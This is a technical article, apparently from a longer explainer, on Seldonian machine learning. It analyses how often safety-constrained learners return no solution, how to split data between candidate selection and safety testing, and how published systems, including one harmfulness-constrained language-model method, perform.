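When a constraint conflicts with performance, plain gradient descent can swing back and forth across the limit. The toolkit's developers report that Adam, an optimiser with momentum, reduced the swings in every problem they tested. Gradient descent can also end well inside the limit. In a run of the same regression problem in the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C*, with 400 candidate points, the final line had an error of 1.56 on the candidate data and about 1.61 on the safety data. The upper bounds in the safety test were −0.24 and −0.27, so the line passed both constraints easily, but it could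 have been more accurate and still passed.

Chittepu and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in 2025. Their algorithm maximises a helpfulness score while keeping a pessimistic estimate of harmfulness below the user's threshold τ:

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where a response's cost is its harmfulness score and

K = ρ1 · t/√B + ρ2 · t/√n2

B is the number of responses in each training batch. The first term accounts for the learner seeing only a small batch at each step. The second is the usual predicted allowance, with ρ2 in place of κ. Chittepu and colleagues also set their factors by trial, choosing ρ1 = 4 and ρ2 = 2 because those values gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness in their experiments.

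The experiments used δ = 0.1, 4,000 safety records and 32 responses per graphics processor at each step. With these settings, the first term is much larger than the second. If B is 32, K is about 0.97, and 0.93 of that comes from the first term. If B counts all four processors, K is about 0.50. The safety test itself adds an allowance of only 0.02 standard deviations, so training aims for a margin at least 24 times as large. This may be why all 30 models passed the test in one experiment, though 30 passes out of 30 are still consistent with a no-solution rate of up to about 9.5%.

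During training, the learner computes the average and standard deviation from recent costs. Each of the four processors keeps its 256 most recent costs, and the learner pools them, which gives up to 1,024 values. Using more values reduces noise, but the older costs come from slightly earlier versions of the model, so the prediction lags behind the current model.

Including the standard deviation means the gradient penalises a response both for its cost and for being far from the average cost in either direction. When a response is more than 1/K standard deviations below the average (about one, with K = 0.97), the second penalty outweighs the benefit of being less harmful, and training discourages it from becoming more harmless. The t-test has the same property, since one unusually good record can widen the interval by more than it improves the average.

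Chittepu and colleagues compared their algorithm with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits only the average cost. At the two strictest of five thresholds, Safe RLHF produced models that broke the limit, while their algorithm met all five. They ran only one trial per threshold, so the result is little evidence of how often either method would succeed, but it is consistent with training with a larger margin.

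### Replacing the fixed factor

Part of the problem has a standard solution. Suppose the learner has a single model, chosen without looking at either dataset. The difference between its averages on the safety data and the candidate data has a standard deviation of σ√(1/n1 + 1/n2). If the learner wants the chance of wrongly predicting a pass to be at most β, it can use

κ = 1 + (z_{1−β}/z_{1−δ}) · √(1 + n2/n1)

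For δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the formula gives a factor of 2.1 when the two datasets are equal in size, 2.2 when 40% of the records are candidate data, and 2.7 when only 20% are. Doubling is roughly right for an even split but too small for the one-fifth split that Thomas and colleagues used in 2015. These values are minimums because the formula ignores the search, and a learner that tries many models needs a larger factor.

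To account for the search, the learner could bound the largest error among all the models it considers. Krishnamurthy, Lyubarskaja and colleagues (*Data-driven Error Estimation*, 2024) derive such a bound from the data, for finite and infinite classes of estimates. Their method adapts to the correlation between the errors, which matters because similar models make similar errors on the same records. In candidate selection, the bound could replace the fixed factor with one that grows when the search can cover a wider range of models. It would probably be cautious, since it covers the worst error in the whole class and the search returns only one model.

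Alternatively, the learner could hold back part of the candidate data for the prediction, as the 2015 algorithm does in its cross-validation. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses a similar design for selective prediction, where a system abstains unless it is confident enough to answer. The method splits the planning data in half, builds eight candidate ways of grouping cases on one half, and uses the other half to estimate how many cases each would let the system answer. It keeps the best one, refits the confidence score on all the planning data, and certifies the result on separate data. Choosing among eight options on fresh data is much less likely to favor one that looks good by chance than choosing among thousands on data the search has already used, but the first half has to be large enough to produce good candidates.

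*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) gives some evidence for holding data back. For estimating a quantity chosen using the same data, it compares widening the usual confidence interval with data fission, which divides the information in each observation between selection and estimation. In its simulations, even the best possible widened interval was wider on average than the one from data fission. The comparison covers confidence intervals, not predictions of a later test, so it does not show that cross-validation beats doubling in candidate selection.

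## How quickly does the no-solution rate fall, and does it reach zero?

As data grow, the no-solution rate can fall to zero, level off well above zero, or climb towards 100%. The outcome depends mainly on where the best available model lies:

| Best available model | No-solution rate as data grow |
|---|---|
| Well inside the constraint | Falls to zero, and quickly once it starts to fall |
| On the edge of the constraint | Levels off, at roughly 20% with common settings |
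| Outside the constraint, like every other model | Stays at 1 − δ or above |

The first two rows describe the basic learner, with one candidate, one safety test and a fixed inflation factor κ. The last row applies to any learner that keeps the guarantee.

### A model well inside the constraint

Suppose the office's search always ends at the 10% filter, so the margin is always 5 points. Over many random samples, the filter's average g on the safety data is roughly normal, with mean −Δ and standard deviation σ/√n2. The t-test adds an allowance of about z_{1−δ}σ/√n2, and the filter passes if the total is at most zero. The probability of this is about

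Φ(Δ√n2/σ − z_{1−δ})

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below x. The no-solution rate is one minus this value. For the office, Δ/σ is one sixth. The table compares the formula with exact rates, which come from counting the outcomes that pass each test:

| Safety messages | Formula | t-test, exact | Hoeffding test, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68% | 57% | 100% |
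| 100 | 49% | 55% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 24% | 27% | 97% |
| 400 | 5% | 6% | 77% |
| 800 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 26% |

The formula is rough for small samples because the number of hidden messages must be a whole number. With 100 messages, a filter that hides exactly 10 misses the cap by less than 0.01 percentage points, and whether that one outcome passes or fails changes the no-solution rate by 13 percentage points.

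The rate falls slowly at first and then quickly. Cutting it from 49% to 5% takes four times as many messages, but a further doubling cuts it to 0.1%. If the margin is fixed, a user who sees NSF on most runs may therefore be close to the amount of data at which NSF becomes rare.

Solving the earlier Hoeffding condition for β instead of n2 gives a firm upper limit on the rate:

no-solution rate ≤ exp(−2(Δ√n2/R − √(ln(1/δ)/2))²)

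This holds once the allowance is smaller than the margin, which takes 599 messages for the office. The upper limit on the no-solution rate is 30% at 1,600 messages, 0.6% at 3,200 and about two in ten million at 6,400. The limit is loose, since the Hoeffding test's actual rate at 1,600 messages is about 0.5%.

*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) uses a similar argument to analyse a control-design algorithm that keeps proposing designs and validating each one on M random samples. If a design's true failure rate is a fixed distance 2ε below the limit, then once M is large enough the design fails validation with probability at most e^(−2Mε²). The bound uses only half the distance because the validation rule is stricter than the limit and approaches it only as M grows. If each attempt has at least some fixed positive chance of proposing such a design, the algorithm finds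 an acceptable one in finitely many attempts with probability one. A Seldonian learner doesn't have this advantage, because it gets only one attempt for each set of safety data.

### A model on the edge of the constraint

A fixed margin is the easy case. The constraints people need to enforce usually conflict with performance, since ordinary training will often satisfy the others anyway. When there is a conflict, the best model lies on the edge of what the constraint allows, with no margin. The filter with a strictness setting is an example, since the search always raises the setting as far as the predicted bound allows.

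The chance that such a candidate passes follows in four steps:

1. The search stops at a model whose average g on the candidate data is −κz_{1−δ}σ/√n2.
2. The model passes if its average on the safety data is at most −z_{1−δ}σ/√n2. The safety average can therefore be worse than the candidate average by up to (κ − 1)z_{1−δ}σ/√n2.
3. Each average differs from the model's true g by a random error. The errors are independent, so the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of σ√(1/n1 + 1/n2).
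4. Dividing the room in step 2 by the standard deviation in step 3 gives a pass probability of about

Φ((κ − 1)z_{1−δ} / √(1 + n2/n1))

The result does not depend on σ or the total amount of data. More data make both averages more accurate. This is exactly cancelled by the smaller allowance, which lets the search choose a candidate closer to the limit.

The office can see this with κ = 2, δ = 0.05 and a fifth of its messages in the candidate data:

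| Safety messages | Harm rate at which the search stops | Highest harm rate that passes the test | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.7% | 13.2% | about 77% |
| 4,000 | 13.2% | 14.1% | about 77% |
| 16,000 | 14.1% | 14.5% | about 77% |
| 64,000 | 14.5% | 14.8% | about 77% |

The office's spam filter improves as its data grow, but the office gets "no solution found" (NSF) just as often. With κ = 1, the chance of passing would be 50% in every row.

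The formula is a heuristic, not a published theorem. It assumes the errors are normally distributed and ignores selection bias, the search's tendency to pick models that look safe by luck. This bias would make the true pass rate lower than the formula's value. For a single strictness setting the bias should be small, because filters with nearly the same strictness hide nearly the same messages. Their errors rise and fall together, so the search has little room to pick a lucky one. It has much more room with a model that has thousands of weights.

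Several constraints raise the no-solution rate further if the best model lies on the boundary of more than one. If a candidate had a 79% chance of passing each test and the tests were independent, it would pass two tests 63% of the time and ten tests less than 10% of the time, however much data the user collected.

### The tutorial's regression experiment

The best solution to the tutorial's line-fitting problem lies at the lower error limit of 1.25. UMass ran 1,000 trials of the algorithm at each dataset size, doubling from 32 to 65,536 points, and measured each solution's true error on 100 times as many points as the largest training set.

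The algorithm returned no solution on the smallest datasets. The solution rate then rose, and UMass reports that it "stabilizes around 80%". With κ = 2, δ = 0.1 and the tutorial's split of 40% candidate data and 60% safety data, the formula above gives 79%.

The width of the allowed range, 1.25 to 2.0, explains the early part of the curve. With little data, the allowances on the two sides overlap. By the t-test's formula, a typical line can't pass both tests with fewer than about 100 points, and the search can't find a line that satisfies both doubled predictions with fewer than about 400. Beyond that, the search can choose among lines that satisfy both, and it picks ones with lower error. In UMass' plot, too, the solutions start near the middle of the range and move down towards 1.25 as data grow.

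The agreement between 79% and "around 80%" is encouraging, but it is only one comparison. With 1,000 trials, a measured rate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The plateau also provides less independent evidence than its length suggests, because each trial's larger datasets include its smaller ones. Selection bias can have little effect in this problem because the search minimises the same error that the constraint limits, so every line at the limit scores equally well and a lucky one has no advantage.

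The plateau could also occur because the optimiser fails to find a good line in about a fifth of the runs. Rerunning the experiment with other values of κ would help separate the two explanations, since the formula predicts a plateau at 50% for κ = 1 and at 95% for κ = 3.

The learner was rarely wrong, so frequent errors do not explain the plateau. Even at the sample size where it did worst, the algorithm violated a constraint in 0.5% of trials, while the user allowed 10%. By the reasoning in the four steps, the doubled allowance keeps the candidate truly inside the limit about 98% of the time. Most of the solutions that the test rejected were therefore acceptable models. Ordinary least squares, which always returns a line, frequently went below 1.25.

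### When no model satisfies the constraint

If every model violates the constraint, the guarantee keeps the no-solution rate at or above 1 − δ, no matter how much data there is. If there are several constraints that no model can meet together, the lower limit is one minus the largest δ.

In practice the no-solution rate usually rises with more data. If the best filter available to the office hid 16% of legitimate mail, its chance of passing the t-test would be about 2.8% with 100 safety messages, 0.6% with 1,000, and negligible with 10,000.

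A filter with a true harm rate exactly at the 15% limit satisfies the constraint, since g is zero, but it passes the test only about 5% of the time, no matter how much data there is. If it is the safest filter the office has, the office will get NSF about 95% of the time even though a permitted filter exists.

Under some constraints, no model can have a positive margin. Suppose a bank requires that two groups of borrowers have exactly the same average outcome. Then g is the absolute size of the gap, which is never below zero, so the upper bound on g will practically always be above zero. The bank has to allow a gap of some size ε and use g = |gap| − ε, and its choice of ε determines whether more data can ever help.

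### Proofs that the rate reaches zero

A learner is consistent if its solution rate approaches one as data grow, provided that some model strictly satisfies every constraint. In 2025, Weber, Metevier and colleagues proved in *Beyond Prediction* that THEIA is consistent. THEIA is a classification algorithm that limits the later effects of a classifier's predictions, such as the effect of a loan decision on people's finances. The proof extends a strategy that Metevier and colleagues had developed for contextual bandits, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which the learner makes one decision per case. It uses a classifier's estimated loss in place of a policy's estimated reward.

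The theorem is that the probability of returning a model that satisfies the constraint tends to one as the amount of data grows. This is stronger than the safety guarantee in one respect, because the guarantee allows errors on a fraction δ of datasets however large they are, while a consistent learner's probability of error tends to zero.

The proof uses four assumptions:

- The confidence bounds are valid, so the usual conditions for Hoeffding's inequality or the t-test hold.
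- Similar models have similar scores, except at a countable number of breaks.
- Some model θ* has a margin larger than a fixed positive number ξ.
- Each model's average loss on the data converges to its true expected loss.

THEIA also applies importance sampling to records of an earlier classifier's decisions, so that classifier must meet the same condition as the old policy in reinforcement learning.

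The argument then runs as follows:

1. Call a model unsuitable if it violates the constraint or satisfies it by less than ξ/2.
2. For any one model, the average on the candidate data converges to the true g, and the allowance shrinks to zero even after doubling. The predicted bound therefore converges to g.
3. With enough data, the search scores θ* on its loss alone. It gives each unsuitable model a penalty score, made up of the largest loss of any model on the candidate data plus the predicted bound.
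4. Because similar models have similar scores, step 3 extends from single models to all models at once. The chance that the search picks an unsuitable model tends to zero.
5. The candidate's margin is then at least ξ/2, and the bound on the safety data converges to the candidate's true g, so the chance of passing tends to one.

Step 5 needs a margin that does not shrink, and the basic algorithm does not guarantee one. THEIA provides one by changing the search to predict a pass only if the predicted bound is at most −ξ/4, instead of zero. Weber and colleagues write in a footnote that they use this threshold to ensure consistency. The safety test still compares its bound with zero.

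The buffer turns a model on the edge into a model with a fixed margin. For the office, a buffer of one point would change the pass probability to

Φ(((κ − 1)z_{1−δ} + 0.01√n2/σ) / √(1 + n2/n1))

which now grows with the data. With σ = 0.35, the no-solution rate would be about 13% at 1,000 safety messages, 6% at 4,000 and 0.9% at 16,000, in place of a constant 23%. The cost is permanent. Even with unlimited data, the search would stop at a harm rate of 14%, and the office would never get the extra spam that a filter just under 15% would catch.

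The user also has to choose ξ without knowing what margins are achievable. If ξ is set so high that no model meets the −ξ/4 threshold, THEIA's score favours the model with the lowest predicted bound. This model can still pass the safety test, in which case the user would get a less accurate model rather than NSF.

Two steps of the printed proof need repair. The first problem is a mismatch between thresholds. Step 1 counts a model with a margin between ξ/4 and ξ/2 as unsuitable, but the model meets the −ξ/4 rule, so the search doesn't apply the penalty that step 3 requires. Changing the threshold in step 1 to ξ/8 appears to fix this, because a margin of ξ/8 is still enough for step 5.

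The move in step 4 from single models to all models at once is harder to justify. Weber and colleagues approximate the set of models by a countable list, which may be infinite, and argue that the predicted scores converge for all the models on the list together. But on an infinite list, each model's score can converge without any single amount of data being enough for all of them. A standard example is a model with one weight w and output sin(wx). Small changes in w make only small changes in the output, but if w is unbounded, the model can fit almost any finite set of records. If the weights are restricted to a bounded range, a finite list is enough and the step holds, so anyone relying on the theorem should add this restriction.

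### Consistency without a rate

The theorem applies only in the limit of infinite data. It relies on the law of large numbers, which guarantees that averages converge but not at any particular rate, so a learner that returned no solution until it had a billion records could still be consistent.

The office's 10% filter and its more aggressive 14.8% filter show how much data the basic learner can need before it reliably returns a solution. Both filters are strictly below the 15% cap, so with enough data the learner will always return one of them. But whenever the aggressive filter looks good enough on the candidate data, the search picks it, and it often fails the test, so the learner returns no solution.

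With κ = 2, δ = 0.05 and a fifth of the messages in the candidate data, the learner returns no solution on about 8% of datasets when there are 1,000 safety messages. At 70,000 the rate rises to about 10%, because the search picks the aggressive filter more often while the test still rejects it more than half the time. The rate falls to 1% only at about 450,000 safety messages. If the 10% filter were the only candidate, the rate would reach 0.1% with about 800.

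An experimenter who stopped at 65,536 messages would see a flat curve and might conclude that the learner would never improve. A measured plateau therefore can't prove that a learner is inconsistent. Proving that requires an argument about why the margin keeps shrinking, like the one for the strictness setting.

Deriving a rate from the theorem would require knowing how quickly the safety test passes a candidate with a fixed margin and how quickly the search stops choosing unsuitable models. Hoeffding's inequality already bounds the first. The second depends on how many distinct models the search can reach and how similar their errors are, and Weber and colleagues' assumptions do not quantify either.

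### Is the basic algorithm consistent?

UMass poses this as an open question, assuming the search finds the best-scoring model. It adds that researchers designed the algorithm that has a known proof specifically to make that proof possible, and that a proof for the basic algorithm would make those design choices unnecessary.

Two later papers, both from 2025, do not change the answer. Weber and colleagues proved consistency for a search that uses the buffer. Chittepu and colleagues proved only that their method for language models keeps the safety guarantee.

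The heuristic suggests that the no-solution rate does not reach zero, at least when the best model lies on the edge of the constraint. The strictness setting appears to be a counterexample to the rate reaching zero, because the pass rate levels off at about 77% even though many settings satisfy the cap strictly and the search has only one number to choose. A full proof would have to show that the errors are normal in the limit and move together near the cap, but these are standard properties of averages over a family of filters that varies with one setting. If the argument holds, the basic algorithm can be consistent only under an assumption that keeps the best model away from the edge, which would exclude most constraints that conflict with performance.

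The no-solution rate can also tend to zero without a constant buffer, because the formula's pass rate tends to one if κ grows with the data. The candidate can still approach the limit as long as κ grows more slowly than √n2. Suppose the office used κ = 2 with 1,000 safety messages, 3 with 10,000 and 4 with 100,000. The no-solution rate would be about 23%, then 7%, then 1.4%. With 100,000 messages, the search would stop at a harm rate of about 14.3%, compared with 14.6% if κ stayed at 2. The office would give up a little performance at each size, but this loss would shrink to zero as the data grew.

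Chittepu and colleagues' method may avoid the plateau without being designed to. Most of the margin their training aims for depends on the batch size, so that part does not shrink as the data grow. With batches of 32 responses, a model that achieved this margin would almost always pass a t-test on only 50 safety records. This fits their 30 passes out of 30 on datasets of only 1,000 records. Like the buffer, this margin reduces helpfulness, and more data will not reverse the loss unless the batches grow too.

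## How should the data be divided between choosing and testing?

For a model on the edge of the constraint, the pass rate depends on how the user divides the data, not on how much data there is. An office that gets NSF too often can therefore change the pass rate by adjusting the split fraction ρ (the share of all records that goes into the candidate data), without labelling more messages.

### What each part buys

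Candidate data help the learner find a better model and predict the result of the safety test more accurately. Safety data only reduce the test's allowance, since the learner may not use them to improve the model.

Suppose the office has 1,000 legitimate messages. Raising the safety data from 200 messages to 800 halves the allowance, but it also cuts the candidate data from 800 to 200, which doubles the typical error in the harm rates that guide the search.

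Some splits leave too little safety data for any model to pass. A 1% cap needs at least 299 harm-free records at δ = 0.05, so an office that keeps 200 of its 1,000 messages for the safety test will get NSF however good its filter is. Constraints on subgroups make this more likely. If 5% of the mail is in Spanish, a safety set of 200 messages will contain about 10 Spanish ones, fewer than the 19 needed for a 15% cap on that group. Keeping 800 messages for the test would give about 40.

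### What researchers have used

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues used only 20% of the data for choosing, which made sense because their tests used importance sampling and so needed many trajectories.

The tutorials use 40% of the data for choosing and 60% for testing. UMass Amherst calls this "an arbitrary choice" and says the best split is an open question. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D* uses the same split for a model that predicts credit risk from 1,000 people's records, with a fairness constraint on gender.

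Chittepu and colleagues, working with language models, put a much larger share of their data into training. In one experiment they trained on 72,000 samples and reserved 4,000, about 5% of the total, for the safety test. A 60% safety share would have reduced the test's allowance from about 0.02 standard deviations to about 0.006. Because their training aimed for a wide margin, the extra safety data would have made almost no difference, and the model would have lost more than half of its training data.

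### A worked example

Suppose the office has 1,000 legitimate messages and uses κ = 2 and δ = 0.1. The search again raises the strictness setting as far as the predicted bound allows, and σ is 0.3 throughout. The figures below are calculated rather than measured, and the last column comes from the formula for the pass rate of a model on the edge.

| Candidate / safety data | Margin the search demands | Chance of passing |
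|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 0.027 | 72% |
| 40% / 60% | 0.031 | 79% |
| 60% / 40% | 0.038 | 84% |
| 80% / 20% | 0.054 | 87% |

More candidate data appear to help, though not always by improving the prediction of the safety test result. The random difference between a filter's harm rates on the two parts has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points at both 20/80 and 80/20. The pass rate is higher at 80/20 because the smaller safety set doubles the allowance, which leads the search to choose a more cautious filter. With κ = 2, this effect can never raise the pass rate above 1 − δ, here 90%.

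The extra margin reduces the filter's performance because the filter hides less legitimate mail than the constraint allows. Suppose the office's current filter hides 5% of legitimate mail, and each additional percentage point hidden lets a filter catch two more points of spam. A new filter at the 15% cap would catch 20 points more spam than the current one. The margin reduces this gain to 14.6 points with a 20/80 split and to 9.1 points with an 80/20 split.

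The office keeps its current filter after an NSF, so its average gain is the gain from a new filter multiplied by the chance of passing. This is 10.4 points of spam at 20/80, 10.9 at 40/60, 10.3 at 60/40 and 8.0 at 80/20. The 80/20 split produces a new filter most often, but that filter is so cautious that the average gain is the lowest.

The best split changes with the amount of data. With 100,000 messages, every margin is a tenth as large, and the average gains become 13.9, 15.3, 16.1 and 16.5 points. The office can then use most of its data for choosing.

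### Changing κ instead of the split

An office that wants a higher pass rate can also raise κ, which makes the search more cautious without taking any records from the test. To separate the two effects, the table below holds the demanded margin at 0.038 and adjusts κ to match:

| Candidate / safety data | κ that gives a margin of 0.038 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 2.8 | 85% |
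| 40% / 60% | 2.4 | 88% |
| 60% / 40% | 2.0 | 84% |
| 80% / 20% | 1.4 | 68% |

For the same loss of performance, the 40/60 split now gives the highest pass rate, and the 80/20 split is much worse than the others. The tutorials' arbitrary split is close to the best one in this example. The calculation ignores that more candidate data would help find a better model and reduce selection bias. Accounting for these effects would favour a somewhat larger candidate share, especially for a model with many weights.

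The pass rate changes by only four points between 20% and 60% candidate data. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests for treatment effects. The chance of detecting an effect rose and then fell as the split fraction increased, and it stayed close to its peak over a moderate range. A user who avoids the extremes may therefore lose little by not knowing the exact optimum.

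### An experiment that favours more safety data

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) compared three splits in a simulation in *SNPL*, which proposes a method that needs no split. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 people, and a coin toss decided who received a treatment. The learner chose among 2,500 rules for whom to treat. An acceptable rule had to improve one outcome compared with the current rule while keeping a second outcome at no less than 90% of its current level. The tolerated error was 10%, and they ran each split 300 times.

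| Share of data used for choosing | Runs that returned a new rule | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 51% | 0.051 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.040 |
| 75% | 21% | 0.018 |

None of the returned rules violated a constraint, so every new rule was a safe improvement. The rates are uncertain by about five points either way, much less than the gap between the top and bottom rows. The results were similar with 500 or 1,000 rules to choose from.

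Here more candidate data made NSF far more common, while in the office's first table it made NSF rarer. One reason is that the two learners predicted the result of the safety test differently. The office's search, like the 2015 algorithm, calculates its allowance from the size of the safety data. The version that Cho and colleagues tested calculated an ordinary bound on the candidate data and did not adjust it for the size of the safety data.

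With 250 records for choosing and 750 for testing, this makes the search's allowance about 1.7 times as large as the test's, much like setting κ to 1.7. With 750 for choosing and 250 for testing, the search's allowance is only about 0.6 times as large, so the search accepts rules that the test will probably reject. For a model on the edge of a single constraint, the pass rate under this kind of prediction is roughly

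Φ(z_{1−δ} · (√(1 − ρ) − √ρ))

At δ = 0.1, this gives 68%, 50% and 32% for the three splits. The measured rates are lower, as expected with two constraints, but they fall in the same way.

The available margins also differ. The office's search can get any margin it needs by lowering the strictness setting, but in the simulation, rules that improved the first outcome tended to bring the second closer to its limit. A rough calculation from the simulation's design suggests that even the best compromise satisfies each constraint by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A rule with that margin would pass both tests about 23% of the time with 250 safety records, 53% with 500 and 75% with 750. The learner nearly matched that rate with 250 safety records but fell well short of it with 750, probably because 250 candidate records were too few for it to choose a good rule.

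The extra candidate data did not lead to better rules. Counting a run that kept the current rule as no improvement, the average improvement among the new rules was about 0.10 with 25% or 50% of the data for choosing, and 0.09 with 75%. Each rule was a simple cutoff on one of five scores, so the learner probably needed little data to find a good one. This result may not apply to a language model with billions of weights.

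*Data-Driven Tuning in Kernel Specification Tests* also suggests that a simple choice needs little data. This 2025 paper studies statistical tests of whether a model has the right form, and uses the candidate data only to tune the test. The researchers always reserved 400 records for testing and varied the number used for tuning from 44 to 400. For fixed departures from the assumed model, the chance of detecting a problem hardly changed, though in one of the harder cases it rose from 52% with 44 tuning records to 60% with 200.

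A small safety set also makes approximate tests less reliable. In an experiment with real data on text-message notifications, Cho and colleagues found that up to 44% of the policies the learner returned violated a constraint. The learner had 500 records or fewer and used 75% of them for choosing, which left at most 125 for testing. They attribute the violations to the normal approximation, which is poor in small samples. Because the 44% is a share of returned policies, not of all runs, it does not by itself prove that the learner exceeded its 10% error limit.

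### The luck of a single split

The random assignment of records to the two parts can determine whether the user gets a model. In the strictness example, this assignment accounts for almost all of the no-solution rate. Whether the filter passes depends on the difference between its harm rates on the two parts, and reshuffling the same dataset changes this difference about as much as collecting a new one would.

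Suppose the office splits the same 1,000 messages twice at random, with 40% for choosing, κ = 2 and δ = 0.1. Each split has about a 79% chance of producing a filter, so about a third of the time one split will produce a filter and the other will return NSF. Reshuffling until a split produces a filter could increase the probability of error. By the bound for repeated runs, ten attempts at δ = 0.05 could raise it to as much as 50%.

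In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) also measured how the random split of the data affects the choice between learning algorithms. They compared six combinations of an algorithm and its settings on 1,000 records from a simulator of sepsis treatment. For most combinations, both the quality of the resulting policy and its estimated quality changed a great deal with the split.

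Nie and colleagues also proved that on some problems a single split has a substantial chance of selecting the wrong algorithm. In their example, successful trajectories are rare, so one part of the data may contain none. If the training part has none, no algorithm can learn the good policy, and if the validation part has none, the learner can't recognise it. They used two equal parts, and they warn that a single 80/20 split can fail even more often.

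Their remedy is to split the data many times, train each algorithm on one part of each split, and average its scores on the other part. The learner picks the algorithm with the best average and retrains it on all the data. In their example, the chance of picking the best algorithm approaches one as the number of splits grows.

A Seldonian learner cannot do this with its safety data, because retraining on every record would leave no unused records for the test. It can do this within the candidate data, and the cross-validation in the 2015 algorithm is one version. Repeatedly splitting the candidate data makes the choice of model more stable, but the final test still depends on a single division between candidate and safety data.

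How the learner assigns the records also matters. The UMass Amherst code takes the first 40% as candidate data without shuffling. This is harmless for the tutorial's artificial data, whose points are independent. But if an office's messages were in date order, the filter would learn from old mail and be tested on new mail. The test result would describe the recent period, which might be what the office wants, but the learner's prediction of that result from the older mail could be badly wrong.

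According to *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025), clustered data must be split by cluster, not by individual observation, because the two parts must be independent. If one sender wrote 30 of the office's messages, all 30 should go into the same part. Otherwise the filter could learn to recognise that sender's mail and look safer on the safety data than it would be with new senders. The 30 messages would also count as fewer than 30 independent records in the test.

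### Theory on the size of the held-out part

Statisticians have long used data splitting to avoid choosing a hypothesis and testing it on the same records. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, traces the practice back to at least a 1975 paper by David Cox. According to the review, the method works however the choice is made, even by an informal look at the data, and the test needs no special formulas. However, the records used for the choice contribute nothing to the test. The guarantee holds for any split fraction, so it doesn't help the user pick one.

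Choosing the best fraction requires a way to compare the benefit of training data with the benefit of test data. McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, do this for the task of estimating a model's prediction error. They add the model's expected error, which grows as training data shrink, to the variance of the estimate, which is at most

4σ²E(m)/m

when the noise is symmetric. Here m is the number of held-out records, σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome, and E(m) is the error that remains after subtracting the noise. The procedure has four steps:

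1. Measure the model's error with one record held out, with a fifth of the data held out, and with half held out.
2. Fit a curve through the three results to estimate E(m) for every m.
3. Add the variance bound to the curve.
4. Choose the m with the smallest total.

They predicted the ages of abalone, a kind of shellfish, using a dataset of 4,177 animals. As the assumed noise variance rose from 0.01 to 1, the best number of records to hold out rose from 221 to 951 for a linear model and from 143 to 450 for a random forest, a more flexible model that benefits more from extra training data. They conclude that no single split is best for every dataset and model, and that a conventional split such as 80/20 implies an unstated assumption about noise.

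All these held-out shares are below 25%, while the Seldonian tutorials use 60%. The shares do not conflict, because the aims are different. McAlinn and Takanashi penalise the variance of an estimate, which shrinks in proportion to 1/m. A safety test adds an allowance that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, so extra test data helps more. A noisy estimate is also still usable, while a safety test that narrowly fails gives the user no new solution.

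*On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies a problem closer to the Seldonian one. Split conformal prediction uses held-out records to put an interval around each prediction, with a guarantee on how often the interval contains the true value. The guarantee holds for any split, and the split affects only how wide the intervals are. The paper finds that equal parts are not generally optimal and that the best ratio depends on the learning algorithm. At the optimum, the size of one part is roughly a power of the size of the other, so the best fraction changes as the dataset grows unless that power is one.

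For large datasets, the paper proposes estimating the best ratio on a small subsample, where trying several splits takes little compute. A Seldonian learner could do the same if it kept every record from the subsample in the candidate data. If it reused any of them in the safety data, the choice of split would depend on records that are supposed to be fresh.

### Deciding the split as the data come in

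Another proposal is to treat the split as an optimal stopping problem, a decision about when to stop gathering information and act. The learner would start with all the records unseen, in random order, and move them into the candidate data a batch at a time, rather than fixing ρ in advance. After each batch it would search for a model, estimate the chance that the model would pass a test on the remaining records, and then either stop and run the test or take another batch.

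The office might start the search with 100 of its 1,000 messages and add 50 at a time. If the best filter after 200 messages has a harm rate far below the cap, the office could stop and use the other 800 for the test. If many filters are still close together, searching with a few hundred more messages might be worth the wider allowance. The office can't move messages back to the test after the search has used them, because they are no longer fresh.

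This approach would keep the safety guarantee. The decision to stop depends only on messages the learner has already seen, and the messages are independent and in random order, so the remaining ones are still a fresh sample for the chosen filter. The learner would test the filter only once, on those remaining messages.

Finding a good stopping rule is still an unsolved problem. To decide whether another batch is worth taking, the learner has to predict, before seeing the data, how much the next model will improve. It also has to repeat the search after every batch, which would take a lot of computation for a large model.

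A simple rule such as "stop when the predicted chance of passing is high" would tend to stop when the candidate data happen to make a filter look safer than it is. This selection bias could raise the no-solution rate that the method is meant to reduce.

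## How much data have published systems needed?

In published experiments, Seldonian algorithms have needed from about 1,000 to about 300,000 records to return a model on most datasets. Only a few studies have measured how often the algorithms return a model, and several of those plot the rate as a curve and state few numbers. The results still show which features of a task increase the amount of data it needs.

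### Language models

In one of the two most recent studies, both from 2025, Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, 30 times under a limit on average harmfulness, with δ = 0.1. For each run they drew 1,000 training records at random from a larger pool, allowing repeats. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none violated the limit when evaluated on a large held-out set.

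They tried only one size, so the result does not show how few records would have been enough. That size is also uncertain. They give 1,000 as the size of what they call the training dataset, and elsewhere give 4,000 as the size of the safety dataset. If the safety records were additional, each run used 5,000 records.

The limit in the 30 runs, a score of zero, was probably easy to meet. In a separate comparison, 98% to 99% of the same small model's responses after this training scored on the safe side of zero. If the scores were roughly normal, their average would be about two standard deviations inside the limit, and a t-test would need fewer than ten records to have a 90% chance of confirming that the average met the limit.

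Safe RLHF, the uncertified method from the earlier comparison, also met a limit of zero, though on a larger model. It broke only the two strictest limits, −9 and −12. Repeated trials at those two limits would give much better evidence of how much data the certified method needs.

The count of 1,000 also leaves out the data used to train a second model, which scores harmfulness. Chittepu and colleagues had already trained that model on people's comparisons of pairs of responses. A user without such a model would have to collect those comparisons too.

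### Foster care and loans

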